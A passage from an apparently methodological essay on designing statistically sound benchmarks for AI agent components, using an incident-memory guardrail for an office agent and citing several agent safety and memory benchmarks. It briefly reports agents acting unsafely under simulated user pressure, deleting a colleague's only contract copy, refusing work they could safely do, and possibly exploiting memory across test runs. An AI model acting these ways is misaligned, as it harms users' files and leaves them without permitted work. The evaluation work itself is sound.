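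Small groups can reasonably object that they lack the resources for any of this. At a discordance of 14.8%, showing equivalence within 2 points takes 3,170 tasks in each arm, or 6,340 runs. Few agent benchmarks have that many tasks. Gringras could collect 60,000 answers because each took only a few model calls, while one ALFWorld game can take 50 steps. In medicine, too, the guideline lists the need for large samples as a disadvantage of trials that compare two active treatments.

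The positive control is the cheaper part. If it raises the pass rate by 30 percentage points and never causes a failure, about 27 shared tasks are enough to detect the effect with 80% power. A team can run the control before the main experiment and, if the effect doesn't show up, spend the remaining money on better scenarios.

A group that cannot run the equivalence test can report its null result as inconclusive and give the interval. Suppose an agent with memory passes 11 of 134 tasks that the plain agent fails, and fails 9 that the plain agent passes. The gain is 1.5 percentage points, the p-value is 0.82, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8. This result doesn't justify saying that the memory had no effect. An operator who would adopt the memory only for a 10-point gain can still use the interval to decide against it for tasks like these, but one who would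 adopt it for 2 points needs more data.

Fixing a margin in advance requires no extra runs, so even a small group should do it and report whether the interval falls within that margin. The group should also report the number of discordant pairs in each direction, how often the component acted and how the positive control performed. Other groups can then combine these results with their own. Reaching 3,170 tasks would take about 24 experiments of 134 different tasks each. The pooled average could still hide opposite effects on different models, as it did for sycophancy, so each group should publish its results by model and by task.

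## What benchmark design can reveal a difference?

With the same number of runs, the office team can learn much more by changing its scenarios than by repeating them. Suppose the team wants to test a guardrail that remembers past incidents. After an incident, such as the deletion of a colleague's only copy of a contract, the guardrail writes a note about what went wrong. Before each later action, the guardrail looks up similar notes and blocks the action if it would repeat a recorded mistake. The ten original scenarios test this guardrail poorly because the plain agent passes them all and no scenario depends on an earlier one.

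### The gain from targeted tasks

Suppose the plain agent breaks a rule in 30% of the tasks where a past incident is relevant, and the guardrail lowers this to 20%. If every task in the benchmark is of this kind, the sample-size formula for two rates gives

7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 290

tasks per arm. Now suppose the trigger rate is only one in ten, and neither agent breaks a rule in the other tasks. The violation rates over the whole benchmark are then 3% and 2%, and the formula gives

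7.85 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

| Tasks that trigger the guardrail | Violations without and with it | Tasks per arm, separate tasks | Shared tasks, if it never causes a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% and 20% | 290 | 78 |
| One in ten | 3% and 2% | 3,800 | 790 |

The guardrail is equally good in both cases. Detecting a gap one tenth as wide would by itself require 100 times as many tasks, but outcomes also vary less when violations are rare, so the increase is about 13-fold.

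A team with a mixed benchmark can recover part of this loss by analysing only the triggering tasks. It would still need to run 2,900 tasks per arm to get 290 triggering ones. It has to use the tasks' content to decide which ones count as triggering, before any run. If it instead selected the runs in which the guardrail fired, it would have no matching set for the plain agent, which has no guardrail.

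### Piloting the plain agent

The team first needs to know how often the plain agent fails. It writes 20 scenario templates with blanks for names, files and folders, and runs the plain agent on five versions of each. About 30 violations in these 100 runs would leave enough room for improvement. If there are only two, the team has to make the tasks harder before testing the guardrail.

Longer tasks are one way to reveal a difference. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to find the cheapest combination of priced tools that would complete a travel-planning task. When the tasks grew from five steps to eight, the share of plans that exactly matched the cheapest one fell from 95.5% to 74.8% for GPT-5 and from 83.7% to 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A component that improves planning would have much more room to raise these scores on the longer tasks. But Qwen3-14B fell from 33.5%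 to 1.6%, so the longer tasks created a floor effect for that model. A benchmark with tasks of several lengths can suit all three models and still be of some use for stronger ones.

The choice of model matters just as much in safety tests. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models through 1,072 scenarios in which a simulated user pressed the agent to do something unsafe. Llama 3.3 70B behaved unsafely in more than 80% of episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in fewer than 10%. A stern safety warning in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour for most models, but the Claude models had little room to improve.

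Jia and colleagues also repeated 180 scenarios with a limit of ten turns instead of four. Unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4% overall, and from 62.9% to 80.0% in the category for errors that build up over many steps. The short limit had hidden some of the failures that a guardrail might prevent.

For the office agent, the team could vary the number of files, the vagueness of the request and the amount of unrelated work between an incident and the task that tests it. Adjusting these settings is safer than dropping templates that seem too easy after a few clean runs, because an agent that fails a template 30% of the time still has a 34% chance of passing three runs in a row (0.7³).

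### An early incident that bears on a later task

Each test of the guardrail has to be a sequence of episodes. In one sequence, the agent deletes the only copy of a contract on Monday, does unrelated work on Tuesday, and on Wednesday is asked to clear old drafts from another team's folder, which holds the only copy of a signed lease. The lesson from Monday applies, but the file, the folder and the wording of the request are new.

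The guardrail's memory must last through each sequence and start empty in the next. Many benchmarks clear it more often than that. CostBench, for example, runs every task with a fresh context and forbids memory between tasks. This stops agents from exploiting patterns in the test, but it also means CostBench cannot show a benefit from remembering earlier tasks.

If the team waits for the agent to make Monday's mistake on its own, about 70% of the sequences will contain no incident, and the guardrail will have nothing in memory to use in them. The team can instead record real incidents from the pilot and give the guardrail the same transcripts before each test. agent-memory-bench's *One neutral feed in. One executed artifact out* describes this method for memory products used by coding agents. Every product receives identical transcripts of past sessions and stores what it selects. The benchmark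 then blocks further writing, so that an agent cannot solve a task and leave the answer in memory for the next run. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't test how well a product updates its memory during use. The team could test that with a smaller set of sequences in which the agent makes its own mistakes and the guardrail keeps writing.

Each of the 34 tasks in agent-memory-bench comes with two solutions written in advance. The naive solution is what a competent engineer would write without knowing the project's history, and it must fail. The informed solution uses the recorded fact and must pass. A program checks both whenever the benchmark's code changes. If the naive solution passes, the task doesn't require memory, so the developers reject it. The office team could write two similar scripts for every generated sequence. The script that deletes all the old files must break a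 rule, and the one that keeps the lease must pass. This check would also catch sequences that have no safe solution.

The memory also needs enough unrelated material. An earlier version of agent-memory-bench gave each product 196 documents, and one standard search method put the right document in its top ten every time. The developers could not tell whether a product had searched badly or the agent had never searched, so they increased the collection to 4,900 documents, and the same method's success rate fell to 88%. With only one incident in its memory, the office guardrail would find the right note every time, so the test would not measure how well it searches.

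Wherever possible, a program should decide whether the agent broke a rule. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, a language model judged the episodes, and human annotators agreed with its label 78% of the time. Many of these cases were hard to judge, since the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. Labelling errors shrink the measured difference between the arms. If a judge mislabels 10% of safe runs and 10% of unsafe ones, true unsafe rates of 30% and 20% appear as 34% and 26%, and the number of tasks needed per arm rises from 290 to about 510.

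### Harmless twins

A guardrail that blocks every deletion would score very well on these sequences, so the team pairs each one with a harmless version. The incident and the request are the same, but the lease now has a verified backup, and its owner has asked for the old copy to be deleted. The guardrail should allow this deletion. If it allows the deletion in each of 290 independent harmless tasks, the team can exclude a false-alarm rate above about 1% with 95% confidence.

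agent-memory-bench goes further and changes what the stored material contains. In one condition the relevant fact is present and correct. In the others it is missing, out of date but stored beside its replacement, contradicted by a second note, or replaced by a similar note about a different part of the project. The last of these is close to the harmless twin, since the agent has to recognise that a similar lesson doesn't apply. The condition with the correct fact is needed too, because an agent that ignored its memory would otherwise lose nothing.

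The benchmark counts a memory as harmful on a task if the agent fails with it and passes without it. Some of these cases will occur by chance. If the memory has no effect and the agent passes 90% of the time, independently, with or without it, the agent will still fail with it and pass without it in 9% of paired runs. The team should compare the number of tasks the agent passes only without memory with the number it passes only with memory.

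Jia and colleagues measured a related failure, the share of episodes in which an agent refused or stopped although it could have made progress safely. Safer models did not generally complete less work. But models with similarly low rates of unsafe behaviour differed substantially in how often they refused unnecessarily, and measuring only unsafe behaviour would have missed this difference.

### Seeds in layers

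The team now needs many versions of each template. CostBench shows how to produce them from a single global seed. It combines that seed with the query's identity and a tool's name, then passes the combination through a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. That number becomes the seed for the tool's price. Each query therefore has its own prices, and anyone with the global seed can reproduce them.

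This layering also keeps the random values matched between the two arms, because a tool's price depends on its name and not on how many random numbers the program has already used. The office team could derive the lease's location in the same way, from the global seed, the template's name and the version number. Adding a template later would then leave the existing versions unchanged.

CostBench can also change prices or disable tools while an agent works. The global seed fixes what these events are, but the timing of every event after the first depends on the path the agent has taken. Two arms with the same seed can therefore face disruptions at different times.

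Qian and colleagues ran two Qwen models with three further seeds to see how much the choice of global seed matters. Both of the measures they compared stayed within 5% across the seeds. That variation is small enough for ranking models that are far apart, but it could hide an effect of only a few points unless both arms share every seed. The three seeds also reuse the same queries, so they test new prices but not new kinds of task.

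### Are generated scenarios independent?

Thousands of generated tasks may all test the same few things. Jia and colleagues divided unsafe behaviour into 16 categories, such as drifting away from the original goal or trusting a misleading summary. For each category, experts wrote a specification and seven complete scenarios, and GPT-5.4 used these to write 100 more. A filtering step kept 60 of the 100, with limits on how many could share a subject or a type of tool. This gave 67 scenarios per category and 1,072 in total.

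All 67 scenarios in a category share one specification, and the 60 generated ones also imitate the same seven examples. A guardrail that detects misleading summaries may help in most scenarios in the category that features them and in few others. Jia and colleagues' safety warning was similarly uneven, helping noticeably in several groups of categories but much less in the group that includes misleading context.

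For a claim that extends to other kinds of risk, correlation between the guardrail's effects on scenarios in the same category can greatly reduce the effective sample size. With 67 scenarios per category, a correlation of 0.05 makes the 1,072 scenarios equivalent to about 250 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.2 makes them equivalent to about 75. GPT-5.4 also wrote the scenarios, played the user who applied the pressure, and served as the main judge, so any peculiarity in what it treats as a risky situation could affect the whole benchmark.

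It is therefore better to use more templates with fewer versions of each. With ρ = 0.1, 300 tasks from ten templates give about as much information as 77 independent tasks, while 300 tasks from 60 templates give about as much as 214. Templates take more work to write than versions, so generated benchmarks tend to have too few of them.

### A placebo arm

The guardrail's instructions may prevent some violations just by reminding the agent to be careful in general. A placebo arm receives the same instructions and the same amount of text, but no incidents. Any difference between the placebo and guardrail arms then comes from the remembered incidents.

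The placebo in agent-memory-bench is text that resembles project documentation but contains nothing from past sessions. It has about as many lines and words as the instruction file that a careful team would maintain by hand. If agents improve with this placebo, extra text of any kind helps. The placebo does not test the effect of a memory product's own instructions, which each product keeps in its original form, so the office team needs the stricter version.

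Other arms in agent-memory-bench test simpler explanations. One agent has no added material, one gets the hand-written instruction file, and one can search the raw transcripts with an ordinary text-search command. Another arm runs the memory product's search automatically and puts the results in the prompt. If this arm succeeds and the normal product doesn't, the memory held the right information and the agent failed to search for it properly. For the office guardrail, the equivalent of the instruction file is a short list of rules that a person writes after reading the same incidents. If the guardrail can't outperform this list, it may not be worth using.

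A placebo comparison usually needs more tasks than the comparison with the plain agent. Suppose violations fall from 30% to 24% with the placebo and to 20% with the full guardrail, so the placebo accounts for six of the ten points. Distinguishing 24% from 20% takes about 1,700 separate tasks per arm, while distinguishing 30% from 20% takes about 290. A team that can run only 300 tasks can still include the placebo arm, but the result will probably be inconclusive.

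### Testing over an agent's lifetime

A test with a few incidents in memory covers only the first weeks of use. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, which follows an agent for 50 to 200 sessions. A generator inserts facts into ordinary conversations, such as the user's library membership number, and later adds similar ones, such as relatives' membership numbers. At fixed checkpoints, the agent answers the same questions about the early facts. It can read its memory then but not change it, so the questions do not affect later results.

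The table gives the accuracy of GPT-6 Luna on these facts with three kinds of memory.

| Memory | After 8 sessions | After 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 100% | 94% |
| Search over the stored history | 99% | 62% |
| Notes that the model edits itself | 90% | 87% |

A test that stopped at session 8 would show almost no difference between the full history and the search, with the search nine points ahead of the notes. By session 50, the search is 25 points behind the notes. The stored history still contains every fact, but the search increasingly returns a similar fact about somebody else. An incident guardrail that searches its notes could fail the same way, blocking actions because of irrelevant incidents and missing the relevant one.

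AgingBench also tests the effect of replacing the model that maintains the memory. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 in one run and kept it in an otherwise identical control run. When GPT-4o mini took over notes that GPT-6 Luna had written, it lost 18 percentage points more of the stored facts than GPT-6 Luna did in the control run. Without the control, they could not have separated the loss caused by the replacement from ordinary forgetting.

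Zhu and colleagues measured variation across 18 timelines per result instead of across repeated runs of one timeline. For the 18-point loss, the standard deviation across timelines was 25 points, which gives a standard error of about 6. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger because, as they acknowledge, some background conversations appear in several timelines, so the timelines are not fully independent.

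Accuracy also fell when Zhu and colleagues replaced direct questions, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?", with tasks that need the same fact without specifying which fact to look up, such as drafting an email to the nutritionist. In the office test, the team should therefore give the agent a folder to tidy and observe what it does, rather than ask the guardrail what it remembers about contracts. The team can also place the recorded incidents at the start of a long history to test whether the guardrail still finds them.

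### Fixing the plan in advance

The team writes 60 new templates for the held-out panel, which nobody uses to develop or adjust the guardrail. The 20 pilot templates remain available for that work. Separating templates is safer than separating versions of the same template, because a developer who has seen one version knows most of what the others contain. CostBench similarly uses different user preferences for the travel requests in its training and test sets.

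Five versions of each template give 300 triggering sequences, and their twins give another 300. The plain agent, the placebo arm and the guardrail each run all 600, for a total of 1,800 runs. The untargeted benchmark would need about 7,600 runs to compare only two arms on separate tasks. Before the main test, a small positive control checks whether the sequences can detect an improvement.

Suppose that in 15% of triggering sequences the plain agent breaks a rule and the guardrail agent doesn't, and that in 5% the reverse happens. The guardrail then lowers the violation rate by the expected ten points, and detecting that drop takes about 150 independent tasks that both agents run. With five versions per template, 300 sequences are worth at least 150 independent ones if the correlation ρ between versions of the same template is at most 0.25.

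The team then writes down its analysis and sets the seeds:

- The main result is the difference in violations between the plain agent and the guardrail on triggering sequences. The team averages it within each template first, so that the interval rests on 60 values and not 300.
- The guardrail may reduce completed work on the harmless twins by at most 3 points.
- The comparison with the placebo is secondary, because the panel is too small to settle it.

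The agent-memory-bench software will not start a measured run until the developers have committed the plan to version control. They may add corrections below the plan, but they may not edit a prediction after seeing the result.

Logs have to show that the guardrail was working. If a memory server fails to start, the transcript contains no memory lookups and looks the same as if the agent had chosen not to search. agent-memory-bench therefore discards a run unless there is proof that each arm's component was connected. This favors arms with a component, because only they can have their worst runs discarded for a failed connection. The benchmark also publishes results for all completed runs, including those with a failed connection. The office team should do the same, and log each note that the guardrail retrieves and each action it blocks.

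### The cost of choosing hard cases

A common shortcut is to run the plain agent on many tasks and test the component only on those it fails. Suppose the plain agent has a 50% chance of failing each of 100 harder tasks and a 10% chance of failing each of 100 easier ones. In one run of each task, it fails about 60, of which 50 are harder tasks and 10 are easier ones. If those 60 are run again with a component that does nothing, about 26 fail (25 harder and one easier), so the component appears to have prevented 34 failures.

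This is regression to the mean. The plain agent failed some of the selected tasks through bad luck, which does not repeat. Running it again on the same 60 tasks would also produce about 26 failures, showing that the component did nothing. The selected tasks are harder, with a true failure rate of 43% instead of 30%, but the team must compare new runs of both arms.

New runs remove only part of the bias. Some tasks are hard for the plain agent because of a quirk in how it reads a particular prompt, and any change to the prompt, even a useless one, may avoid the quirk. The placebo arm would show this, because it would improve as well. Selecting failures also removes the tasks that the plain agent reliably passes, where a component could do harm. The office design avoids both problems by choosing templates for their content rather than for the plain agent's results.

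Generated tasks may also differ from real work. Two annotators checked the risk label, realism and tools in 160 of Jia and colleagues' generated scenarios, and 96% of their ratings were acceptable or better. This shows that the scenarios are plausible, but not that they resemble what a deployed agent encounters. Jia and colleagues note that their simulation cannot fully reproduce ambiguous situations and unreliable tools, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit of their planted facts. A team can reduce the gap by basing its templates on incidents from its own logs.

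Finally, the team has to estimate how common each kind of task is and weight the results accordingly, because results on triggering tasks alone don't predict the guardrail's effect in ordinary use. Suppose a past incident is relevant in one office task out of 200. In 10,000 tasks, 50 would be relevant, and the guardrail would lower the number of violations from 15 to 10. If it also blocks 1% of the 9,950 harmless tasks, it will stop about 100 pieces of legitimate work to prevent five violations. That may be worthwhile if each violation destroys a contract, but not if the files are easy to restore.
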